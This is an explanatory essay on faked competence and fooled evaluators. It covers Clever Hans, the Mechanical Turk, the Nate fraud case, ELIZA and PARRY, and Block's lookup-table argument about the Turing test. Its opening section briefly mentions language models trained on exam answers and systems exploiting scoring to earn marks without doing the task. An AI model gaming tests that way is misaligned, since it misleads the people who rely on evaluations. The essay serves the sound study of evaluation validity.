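# Faked competence: how machines have fooled their evaluators, and what that means for claims of general capability

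## What faking competence means, and the case of Clever Hans (1770–1907)

Faked competence is success on a test by a method that fails when the test changes in a way that should not matter. Historical examples include an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man inside it, a horse that seemed to do fractions, computer programs that people mistook for a psychiatric patient or a teenage boy, and language models that had already been trained on the exam answers. This matters because people now rely partly on test results when they give work to AI systems, and a good result is useful only if the ability behind it carries over to that work.

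Competence is an ability that holds up on new tasks of the same kind. A child who can add, for example, will get 47 plus 38 right without having met that sum before. Performance is the result on one occasion, and it can be worse or better than the person's competence. A tired accountant may botch a sum, and a lucky guesser may pass a quiz. Broad competence, or general capability, extends across many unrelated kinds of task, including some that nobody prepared the system for. A good office assistant who can also calm an angry caller and fix the printer has a modest amount of it. A pupil who has memorised the answer key is faking competence, and gets full marks only until the teacher reorders the questions.

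Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park has little construct validity as a test of driving in traffic. The idea comes from psychology, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Kearns objects that researchers report benchmark scores as if they were capabilities, even though users want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on one mathematics test.

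Competence can be faked without anyone cheating, so the word "faked" here describes the result and does not imply an intent to deceive. Rewarding right answers also rewards whatever method produced them. A horse that gets a carrot for the correct number of taps will settle on any method that brings carrots, and its owner may be as unaware of the method as everyone else.

A finding of faked competence also settles nothing about consciousness. A pocket calculator can add numbers it has never been given before, so its ability generalises, but hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything. A horse very probably feels hunger and irritation, and may still be unable to add. Testers can find out whether an ability generalises by changing the task and checking the answers, but they need other evidence to find out whether the machine or animal experiences anything. People have often confused the two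 questions, as they did in Berlin in 1904.

Evaluators go wrong in at least five ways. A hidden person may do the work credited to the machine. The questioner may reveal the answer through posture, tone or wording, and the people who write a dataset may reveal it by leaving patterns that predict the right answer, which researchers call shortcuts. The judge may read understanding into a program's vague replies, which is known as the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 chatbot. The system may have had access to the answers beforehand. Or it may exploit the scoring to earn marks without doing the task. One case can involve several of these.

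### The man in the cabinet and the call centre

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court, showed Empress Maria Theresa a life-size figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before a game Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors and held a candle behind the clockwork so that the audience could see through it. Then he wound up the machine, and the figure moved its pieces with a mechanical arm and beat most of its opponents.

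A strong chess player was hidden inside. He sat on a sliding seat and shifted from one end of the cabinet to the other as the doors opened and closed in a fixed order. Magnets in the pieces moved small markers on the underside of the board, so he could follow the game by candlelight, and a linkage let him work the figure's arm. The Turk, as people called it, toured Europe and later the United States under a second owner, with a succession of players in the box. Many spectators guessed that someone was inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued this in print in 1836, partly on the mistaken ground that a true machine would win every game. The secret lasted so long because the exhibitor let the public look inside but controlled which doors were opened and when.

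Customers of an online service cannot see whether people are doing the work. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, 2025). Their claims about the company are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted. Nate offered to complete a purchase on any retail website at a single tap, choosing the size and filling in the billing and shipping details. Saniger allegedly told investors that AI did this without human intervention, apart from a few "edge cases". Prosecutors put the true automation rate at effectively zero. They allege that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and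 that in late 2021 engineers added simple bots to help them.

When investors asked about automation during due diligence, Saniger repeated that the app was fully automated, according to the indictment. Meanwhile, he restricted access to the internal dashboard that tracked automation and told staff that the figures were a trade secret. Like Kempelen, who chose which doors of his machine to open, he controlled what outsiders could inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, filed a parallel civil complaint. *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025), by lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, puts the money raised at about $42 million and uses "AI washing" to mean exaggerated claims about AI. The indictment also states, in a detail CBS News picked out, that Nate set up a new call centre when a deadly tropical storm struck the Philippines in October 2021. The storm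 was in effect an accidental experiment, because weather in the Philippines should not affect software that fills in checkout forms.

### A horse that did fractions

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in his sixties, had spent about four years teaching a Russian trotting horse named Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Around noon each day he showed visitors the results in his courtyard in Berlin. Nobody was hidden there, and he never took a fee. The fullest account is *Clever Hans* (1911), the English edition of a book that Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist at the University of Berlin, first published in German in 1907.

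Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot, nodding, shaking his head or walking over to an object. Asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped 9 and then 10. Asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He gave the day of the week for a date, told the time from a watch, and spelled words by tapping the row and then the column of each letter in a table von Osten drew up. When someone played a dissonant chord, he picked out the note to remove. One day he heard a sentence about a bridge and a road held by the enemy, and the next day he tapped out the 58 numbers that spelled it. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

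Hans also answered other people, which was strong evidence against fraud. The zoologist Carl Georg Schillings arrived in July 1904 as a sceptic, got correct answers while von Osten was away, and became the horse's chief advocate. In the newspapers, one writer attributed Hans's answers to von Osten's slouch hat, and others to the horse's sense of smell or rays from the human brain.

Von Osten's circle had noticed that Hans usually got the answer wrong when the questioner did not know it himself. They attributed this to the horse's character, believing that the sensitive animal perceived the man's ignorance and lost respect for him. This explanation made the most informative fact about Hans look like further proof of his intelligence.

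Thirteen men met on 11 and 12 September 1904 to investigate the case. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, a zoo director, a veterinary scientist, a physiologist of the senses and Carl Stumpf, who directed Berlin's Psychological Institute. They asked only whether von Osten or anybody else was using tricks, meaning intentional signals. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, and others a hand each, while Busch watched his whole body. They saw no signals and reported unanimously that intentional signs were out of the question. They also excluded unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many readers took this as proof that Hans could think, though the commission had not claimed this and had called for further investigation.

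The commission's own records gave reason to doubt that Hans could do arithmetic. In five trials, Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and then von Osten, who did not know the number, came in and told the horse to do a sum with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. The commission thought the way Schillings had phrased two of the requests might explain the errors.

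### Pfungst's experiments

Between 13 October and 29 November 1904, Pfungst worked with Hans in a canvas tent in the courtyard, several hours at a time and about four times a week, with Stumpf and Erich von Hornbostel in attendance. He befriended the horse until it answered him as readily as it answered its master. He planned to test first whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer. If so, the horse could think, and the inquiry was over. If not, it was picking up something from the people around it, and Pfungst would block its senses one at a time, starting with sight, to find out which one it was using.

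Pfungst began with blind tests, in which nobody who could pass on the answer knew it. He showed Hans numeral cards held so that no person could see the face, and alternated these trials with others in which the questioner had looked. In one run, with von Osten asking the questions, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10 when von Osten had not seen the cards, and tapped both numbers correctly once he had. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, fatigue or unwillingness could not explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that nobody knew the total.

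| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials correct | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Naming a musical note | every trial | 1 of 20 |

One series of tests showed that blinding the questioner is not enough if someone else in view knows the answer. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing by, knew those four.

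Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinkers, 15 centimetres square. The questioner stood at the horse's right shoulder, where Hans could hear but not see him, then stepped forward and put the same problem again. Hans got 89 per cent of 56 trials right when he could see the questioner, and 6 per cent of 35 when he could not. In another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner, and he got 18 per cent right. Retellings sometimes attribute the 89 and 6 per cent figures to a separate experiment, which tested whether it mattered if the questioner knew the answer.

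An earlier attempt with smaller blinkers shows how a loose control can produce the opposite result. Hans strained to see round the edges, and 39 of the 108 trials were classed as doubtful. He answered 72 per cent of those correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, so Hans appeared to be right more than half the time without seeing and seemed to need no visual help.

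Hans's accuracy also depended on how far away his questioner was. He was accurate up to three and a half metres. Over the next half metre, correct answers dropped by 60 to 70 per cent. Between four and four and a half metres only a third were right, and beyond that none were. Von Osten conducted most of these trials himself, believing they tested the horse's hearing. But hearing played no part in the tapping, since Hans did just as well when the questioner only thought the question, or thought only of a number.

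Now that he knew the cue was visible, Pfungst watched von Osten until he found it. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and body forward very slightly to see the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly in relief, and Hans stopped. If von Osten stayed a little bent after the jerk, Hans added one more tap with the left foot, which spectators had admired as a show of conviction. Hans also tapped faster when the questioner bent lower, as people did when they expected a large number. When Hans fetched coloured cloths on command, he went by the direction the questioner faced, and by the questioner's calls when he was going wrong.

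The timing evidence was only fair. Observers with stopwatches tried to show that the jerk came before the horse's response, but their first readings were inconsistent for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst got far more convincing evidence by giving the signals deliberately. When he stooped without asking anything, Hans started to tap in 29 trials out of 30. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20 times. Pfungst had earlier given the signals for some time without knowing it. When asked then how many angles a hexagon has, Hans had answered 6, then 2, then 27, following whatever number Pfungst had in mind.

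### Pfungst plays the horse

From November 1904 Pfungst reversed the experiment in the laboratory by taking the part of Hans. A subject concentrated on a number, usually between 1 and 10, while Pfungst tapped with his right hand and watched for a sign to stop. He tested twenty-five people, including children of five and six, without telling them the purpose. All but two made the same small head movement as Hans's questioners, and very few noticed doing it. Pfungst could often tell how a person had split up the number while counting, for instance whether they had counted 12 as 5, 5 and 2.

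Pfungst then had twelve subjects think of ideas such as "up", "left" or "no", each time from a set of four or six. Over 350 trials he named the right one 73 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would have been right at most a quarter of the time. To check that he wasn't imagining the subjects' head movements, he attached levers to their heads and recorded the motion on a revolving smoked drum. In forty recordings from four people, the jerk averaged one millimetre. He responded to it in about three-tenths of a second, close to his estimate for the horse. Subjects who learned how he did it were astonished, and some found it almost impossible to hold the movement back.

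Most people move their heads when they think hard about an expected answer, and a practised observer can work out the answer from the movement. This removes the last reason to suspect that von Osten trained Hans to respond to a secret code, though it does not strictly rule that out. Von Osten's behaviour fits honesty better than fraud. When Hans first failed in the blinkers, von Osten flew into a rage at him, but by the next day he believed in the horse's intelligence as firmly as ever. Later, when Stumpf told him the results, he forbade any more experiments.

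### Why the experts missed it

The commission was looking for a trainer's signals, which Busch would probably have spotted. The actual cue was a movement that Pfungst put at no more than a fifth of a millimetre in von Osten's case, and von Osten was a lively man who was always shifting about. Stumpf admitted that he had expected a faint whisper, if anything, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager missed. Schillings had tried to distract Hans with gestures, but he happened to choose the wrong ones, saw no effect and concluded that visual signs played no part. Even when Schillings later told visitors which movements to expect, many came away certain that there were none.

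The blind trials succeeded because they did not require anyone to spot the cue, which Pfungst could not yet identify. He kept the horse, the card and the place the same and changed only whether the questioner had seen the number. When the questioner had not seen it, the success rate fell from 98 to 8 per cent, so the answers had to depend on somebody who knew them. The tests with blinkers then showed that the horse relied on sight, and only then did Pfungst have to look for a movement. The commission had tried to find one without first narrowing the possibilities in this way.

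Hans's defenders had two serious replies. First, the school official Grabow published a large number of successes in which, he said, the questioner had not known the answer. Pfungst could not examine these properly because Grabow had not described his conditions in enough detail, and he suspected that precautions were missing. Second, Hans was sometimes right when the questioner was wrong. Count zu Castell, a member of the commission, went into the stall on 8 September believing that it was the 7th, and Hans tapped 8. Such cases did more than anything else for the horse's reputation, but Pfungst found only seven among a mass of errors. Questioners who concentrated badly tended to jerk their heads a tap or two late, which he thought certainly or very probably explained four of the seven. He had too little information to explain the other three.

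The range of Hans's subjects had impressed people as much as any single answer. Kearns hopes that, by the law of large numbers, many separate measurements can make up for the faults of any one benchmark. That works only if the faults are independent. Hans passed in arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar, but whenever he answered by tapping, he relied on the same cue, a jerk of the questioner's head. Testing him in more subjects would have added no evidence of his ability as long as the questioner knew the answers.

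Stumpf himself drew one conclusion that the evidence does not support. In his report of December 1904, he took the failure of four years' patient teaching as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, are incapable of conceptual thought. But Hans had never needed to count. He got carrots for stopping when the questioner's head went up, and a horse that had found such an easy method would behave the same way whether or not it could have learned a harder one. The experiments did establish an ability that nobody had credited to horses. Count Lehndorff, a leading authority on horses who had examined Hans, wrote to Schillings that if the animal really reacted to movements no human observer could see, this was "something quite new".

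## ELIZA and PARRY: simple programs credited with understanding (1966–1979)

ELIZA, the first famous conversational program, relied on its users to supply the meaning, much as Clever Hans relied on his questioners for the answers. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s for a shared mainframe that people used through a typewriter. In the sample conversation he published, a woman complains about men, her boyfriend and her father. Near the end she types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there, which looks like a therapist's insight. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program produced such replies, and he expected that once readers understood this, "its magic crumbles away".

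### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA worked from a script, a separate file of keywords with rules for answering each one. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. The program checked each word of the user's sentence, from left to right, against the script's keywords. Each keyword had a rank, with "computer" the highest in DOCTOR, and the program replied using the rules for the highest-ranked keyword it found. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but "everybody" ranks higher, so the program could ask "Who in particular are you thinking of" instead of echoing the sentence.

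During the same scan the program swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your" and "I" became "you". If it reached a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it threw away the rest of the input.

ELIZA then tried the patterns listed under the winning keyword. Each pattern was a few fixed words with gaps between them, and it divided a matching sentence into numbered pieces. Each pattern also had several stock replies, many with a slot for one of the pieces. The program rotated through these replies to avoid repeating itself.

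Suppose a user types "My brother forgot my birthday, and I am furious", having already mentioned a relative once and so used up the first template for family matters. Under the published DOCTOR script, the program would go through these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the highest-ranking keyword | "my" |
| Cut at the comma | "My brother forgot my birthday" |
| Swap pronouns | "Your brother forgot your birthday" |
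| Match the pattern: anything, "your", anything, a family word, anything | (1) nothing; (2) your; (3) nothing; (4) brother; (5) forgot your birthday |
| Fill the next template, "Who else in your family" plus piece 5 | "Who else in your family forgot your birthday" |

The reply sounds attentive, but the program has deleted the only statement of feeling in the sentence. Its only information about brothers is a label marking "brother" as a family word. Piece 5 can be any text, so if the user had typed "My brother zorbled my frimp", the program would have output a question about who else in the family zorbled it.

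If the next message was "It hurt", the program found no keyword in it and usually printed one of four stock replies, such as "Please go on". But whenever "my" was the winning keyword, the program also stored a reworded copy of the sentence, which it could now bring back as "Earlier you said your brother forgot your birthday". The reply to "Bullies" came about in the same way, and nothing in the program connected the bullies with the boyfriend. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum says only that the timing depended on "a certain counting mechanism". *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (Shrager, 2021) explains this mechanism using the recovered source code. A counter ran from 1 to 4 and started again, and if it stood at 4 when a message without keywords arrived, the program printed the oldest stored sentence.

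### Why a therapist

A therapist, unlike a travel agent, can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. Weizenbaum gave the example of a patient who says "I went for a long boat ride" and hears "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. DOCTOR imitated the followers of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who largely reflect a patient's statements back, so even plain echoing was in character.

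The instructions given to users also helped the program. Weizenbaum (1967) reports in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that new users had to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never drop the role. When users did drop it, the replies quickly got worse. So the impressive conversations came from people who had agreed in advance to say the kinds of things the script could handle.

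In that role, the user supplied most of the apparent understanding. People assume that a conversational partner has knowledge and can reason, and they interpret each reply accordingly. An odd reply may even raise their opinion of the partner, because they think up a clever reason for it. Weizenbaum recognized that when these excuses become too many or contradict one another, people can stop believing that the partner understands them. This habit, the ELIZA effect, doesn't require a gullible user, since ordinary conversation depends on it. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes Weizenbaum's comparison with a cocktail party, where people give suitable answers to remarks they have only half understood, and the conversation continues.

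### The secretary, and what Weizenbaum made of her

The best-known user was Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room, although she knew it was a machine. The story shows that a program with no understanding can lead someone to share something private. It is much weaker evidence that she believed the program understood her, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

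In 1967 Weizenbaum told the story as a sign of how well the program kept up its illusion, though he added that a useful program should reveal its misunderstandings rather than hide them. By the time of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he was alarmed that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". When he proposed recording users' conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Some readers thought ELIZA was a general solution to making computers understand language, and some psychiatrists saw the beginnings of automatic therapy. One of them, Kenneth Colby of Stanford, had suggested in 1966 that a computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

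Weizenbaum concluded that people shouldn't give computers tasks that call for human judgement and compassion, however well the computers perform. This is a moral claim that doesn't depend on whether ELIZA understood its users. His earlier worry is more relevant to faked competence. In 1966 he pointed out that officials increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and had to judge its credibility much as ELIZA's users did.

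Nobody knows what share of the original users ELIZA fooled. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it was not human, but he gave no numbers. He proposed experiments, such as gradually making the program worse to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. Shrager argues that ELIZA was a platform for this kind of research and that people mistook the demonstration for the purpose. He can point to the title of Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper, an unpublished outline in the MIT archives, and a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum measured an "artificially intelligent" program's success by the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. I find the case for a research purpose persuasive because of the wording of these documents, but Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, so the evidence from his laboratory is a handful of anecdotes.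 *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers now measure how well ELIZA deceives people by using it as a control in Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text.

### What the recovered code corrects

For about fifty years, hardly anyone who discussed ELIZA had seen its code. Weizenbaum had published the method and the DOCTOR script but not the program. Most people knew it through imitations, first a version written in Lisp that spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and then one in BASIC that a hobbyist magazine printed in 1977. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it running in December 2024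 on an emulation of the original computer. The program crashed if a user typed a number, as in "you are 999 today".

The restored program also helps test an old suspicion that Weizenbaum cheated in the published conversation. The philosopher Peter Millican had noticed that the reply to "Bullies" comes last in its group in the script, when it should have come first, and he took this as a sign of cheating. Anthony Hay, one of the restorers, answered that the 1966 paper describes the choice among those replies as random. Both arguments appear on ELIZAGEN, Shrager's website about the program's history. When Lane and colleagues typed in the woman's lines, the program gave the published reply to "Bullies" and departed from the published conversation in only two places, both because this early version lacked a feature. The machine's half of the conversation therefore seems genuine, but *Joseph Weizenbaum's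 Original ELIZA* judges that Weizenbaum almost certainly made up the woman's half for the paper, or at least heavily tidied up a real conversation.

ELIZA also did more than play a therapist. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five versions and several other scripts, including one for teaching mathematics. In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum showed a version that could calculate. When a user told it that a ball had a radius of 10 and asked for the ball's area, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, so it proposed a sphere and then gave the right figure. When it couldn't interpret a sentence, it said so. Weizenbaum was willing to call this understanding, arguing that people too understand one another only well enough for some purpose. Whether or not that is the right word, the program could find the area of a ball of any radius, which is a real but very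 narrow competence. DOCTOR, from the same family of programs, had no comparable ability.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Colby's own program, PARRY, played a patient, a single 28-year-old man who bet on horses, had quarrelled with a bookmaker and now believed that the Mafia was after him. ELIZA kept almost nothing from one sentence to the next, but PARRY kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. It searched the interviewer's words for insults, threats and anything connected with its delusion. An insult raised anger, and a mention of the Mafia raised fear. The scores fell again during calmer exchanges, with mistrust falling most slowly. The scores and the topic determined the reply. PARRY gave one of its ordinary stored answers when the scores were low, but became hostile or evasive, or refused to continue, when they were high.

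In 1972 Colby and three colleagues published a test of PARRY. Psychiatrists interviewed the program and real patients diagnosed with paranoia over a teletype link, without knowing that one of their interviewees was a program, and rated how paranoid each seemed. Other psychiatrists rated the transcripts. The program and the patients received broadly similar ratings. Colby's group also mailed out pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and asked which was the machine. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 chose correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing.

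The result is less impressive than it sounds. With only 41 replies, the true success rate for psychiatrists could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 67 per cent. More seriously, the judges could only read the transcripts. The interviewers could have asked revealing questions but had no reason to, because they thought they were examining patients.

Weizenbaum replied in 1974 with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. It responded "exactly as does an autistic patient" by not responding at all. His picture of autism was crude, but his logic was sound. If a condition can explain silence, then reproducing a patient's silence does not show how the patient's mind works.

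Colby argued that PARRY was a model of paranoia and was never meant to pass for people in general, so judges should ask in which respects it resembled paranoid patients and where it fell short. His group compared PARRY with patients and with a version of the program that picked its replies at random, a control that Weizenbaum's typewriter could not have matched. Psychiatrists rated the patients best at following what the interviewer said, then PARRY, then the random version. PARRY's way of choosing replies therefore made some difference, but doing better than random is a low standard for a theory of paranoia, because a program can meet it by spotting keywords.

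Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, named this trick "PARRY's finesse" while discussing a later program that had won a round of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, with "whimsical conversation". The designer chooses a persona whose normal behaviour looks like the program's failures. Paranoid people sometimes ignore a question or answer a different one, so when PARRY did this it seemed ill rather than broken. The persona excused replies that made no sense, whereas ELIZA's role as a therapist had excused its lack of knowledge. A judge who accepts the persona therefore discards most of the evidence that could count against the program.

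### McDermott on names

Programmers can fool themselves as well. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. Such a name assumes what the programmer has to show, and it is most likely to mislead the programmer. McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something. He thought that the General Problem Solver, a celebrated program of the 1950s, would have caused less needless excitement under the name "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

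His advice works well on the two chatbots. The DOCTOR script's label BELIEF only marks the verbs "feel", "think", "believe" and "wish" so that a pattern can match any of them. PARRY's fear is a number that rises when certain words appear. If that number were named G0034, the program would select the same replies, but few people would call it frightened. Renaming can't show that an ability is absent, though, because a routine called ADD still adds after someone renames it.

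### How people saw through them

A user who stopped playing the patient could expose ELIZA in minutes. DOCTOR had only four stock replies for messages without keywords, so after a few such messages it repeated the first reply, with at most a reply about an earlier "my" sentence in between. Typing nonsense also exposed the program, because it copied the nonsense into a grammatical reply. When Shieber asked Joseph Weintraub, who wrote the whimsical program, how he would unmask it, Weintraub suggested the same two methods, typing gibberish to see whether it came back or repeating a question over and over.

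People who knew the technique, or knew the job the program was imitating, saw through it more easily. In the 1960s two psychology professors from the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a copy of DOCTOR, laughed, and said it was perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy. Shieber reports that computer experts could readily pick out the programs in the 1991 contest, many of which used ELIZA's tricks. But expertise was little use to judges who couldn't choose the questions. The computer scientists who received Colby's transcripts by post had done no better than chance.

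Reading the code was the most thorough check, but feeling disappointed by it is little evidence that the program lacks ability. Weizenbaum's 1962 article borrowed a point from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that people call behaviour intelligent while they can't see how it comes about and "merely mechanical" once they can. They would say that of a program with real ability too. ELIZA's code was useful because it listed the words the program recognised, and anyone could use that list to work out a sentence that would defeat it. But reading the code didn't reveal every flaw. The restorers had studied it closely for years and didn't discover the crash on numbers until they ran the program.

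## Could a lookup table fake general intelligence? The argument since 1981

ELIZA and PARRY both failed when people could ask whatever they liked, so free questioning looks like a good defence against faked competence. The British mathematician Alan Turing had relied on it before either program existed. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor, had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it really felt. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) replied that examiners already use oral examinations to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

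He imagined one for a machine whose sonnet began by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, rather than a special one like Christmas.

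Each question depends on the answer before it, so a candidate who had learnt only the sonnet would soon be stuck. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing thought the phrase suited a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but doubted that Jefferson would apply it to a machine that kept giving answers like these. A lookup table is a stored list of questions and answers, and such a recording is a table with a single entry. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block considered a table with an entry for every possible conversation.

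### Block's machine

Block began by taking the human judge out of the test. ELIZA had shown how easily people are fooled, he wrote in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its questioner is. He therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a sensible reply. His target was the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He argued against it in steps:

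1. A person can type only so much in an hour, using a limited set of characters, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything one party types is sensible. A large enough team with enough time could in principle list them all, perhaps by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth.
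4. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the questioner types, so it would pass any test of up to an hour.
5. It nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster". It only searches a list, and its programmers thought of every clever remark.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly therefore does not guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

Block supported the fifth step with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, White on one board and Black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own ability. Block's machine similarly repeats its programmers' words, but the programmers finish their work before the test starts. The man inside Kempelen's chess machine, by contrast, had to follow each move before he could answer it.

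Block's argument doesn't require intelligent beings to think as people do. He was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked by quite different mechanisms, and he excluded only processes as simple as searching a list. John Searle used his Chinese room, a thought experiment often discussed alongside Block's machine, to address the different question of whether running a program, however good, could ever amount to understanding.

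Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. An outsider could observe at least one weakness, because the table runs out of replies when the hour is up, while someone who can hold a conversation should be able to continue for another minute. Block answered that few people could last through a ninety-year test either, and that the programmers could always prepare longer conversations. But longer conversations need a bigger table, and his critics focused on how fast it grows.

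### How big the table would be

Suppose a short conversation runs to 1,000 words, counting both sides, and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible conversations is 10,000 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 10^4000 (a 1 followed by 4,000 zeros). The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could hold a whole conversation, a lookup table of all of them would fill 10^3920 universes.

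Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, and Block's programmers would leave most of them out, but the table would still be too large for the universe. To make it fit, they would have to keep only one string in 10^3920, which leaves an average of 1.2 possible words at each point in the conversation. English allows far more choice. A standard estimate by Claude Shannon from 1951 puts ordinary English at about five bits per word, equivalent to choosing freely among 32 words each time. On that estimate, there are still about 10^1505 conversations of 1,000 words.

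The programmers could save space by storing only one good reply at each point, so that the number of entries would depend only on what the judge might type. But the judge may type nonsense, and covering every possible sequence of 500 words would take 10^2000 entries. Even if the judge stuck to ordinary English, the table would need about 10^750. Block also suggested holding the test in Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, but that vocabulary still allows more than 10^2900 strings of 1,000 words.

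Block had done a similar calculation himself. He assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", how many sentences make sense, and got 10^1500 strings for an hour's test of about 100 sentences. He did not think this number damaged his argument.

### What a questioner can find out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett did think it mattered, and he pressed the objection at a conference in 1978, after hearing an earlier version of Block's paper. In a 1985 essay, *Can Machines Think?*, he maintained that the test as Turing conceived it was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". He argued that unrestricted conversation calls on so many abilities that no fake that anyone could actually build would survive it. The sums support his claim for lookup tables, and ELIZA's failure supports it for simple tricks. But his claim covers every trick that anyone might invent, and the failure of the known ones can't establish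 that the rest would fail too.

Stuart Shieber, who had criticised the Loebner Prize for restricting what judges could ask, made the objection more exact. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he borrowed a method from computer science in which someone becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter says that two huge networks of points and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one network, scrambles it, and asks Peter which one it came from. He can work out the answer if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same. Someone guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers would leave Victoria very little reason to doubt him, even though they aren't a proof in the traditional sense.

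Shieber treated the judge in a Turing test as the verifier in an interactive proof. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all the things a judge might type, and the judge draws *k* of them at random. The probability that it handles more than three-quarters of the sample well is less than e^(−*k*/16), where e is about 2.718. That limit is roughly 1 in 500 when *k* is 100, and 1 in 10^27 when *k* is 1,000. The judge can therefore infer a good deal from a modest sample about how the machine would handle other questions. To pass reliably, a machine that relied on a table would have to store replies for at least half of all possible inputs, and half of a number like 10^2000 is still far too many to store.

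Shieber calculated how long a conversation must be before no table could contain every possible input. To set an upper limit on what the universe could store, he divided it into the smallest volumes that physics seems to allow and gave each one a single bit. Rounding up generously, he got 10^200 bits. At five bits per word, the number of possible inputs passes that limit at about 140 words, less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10^1000 times as much, 800 words would be enough. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he reduced the time to a few seconds.

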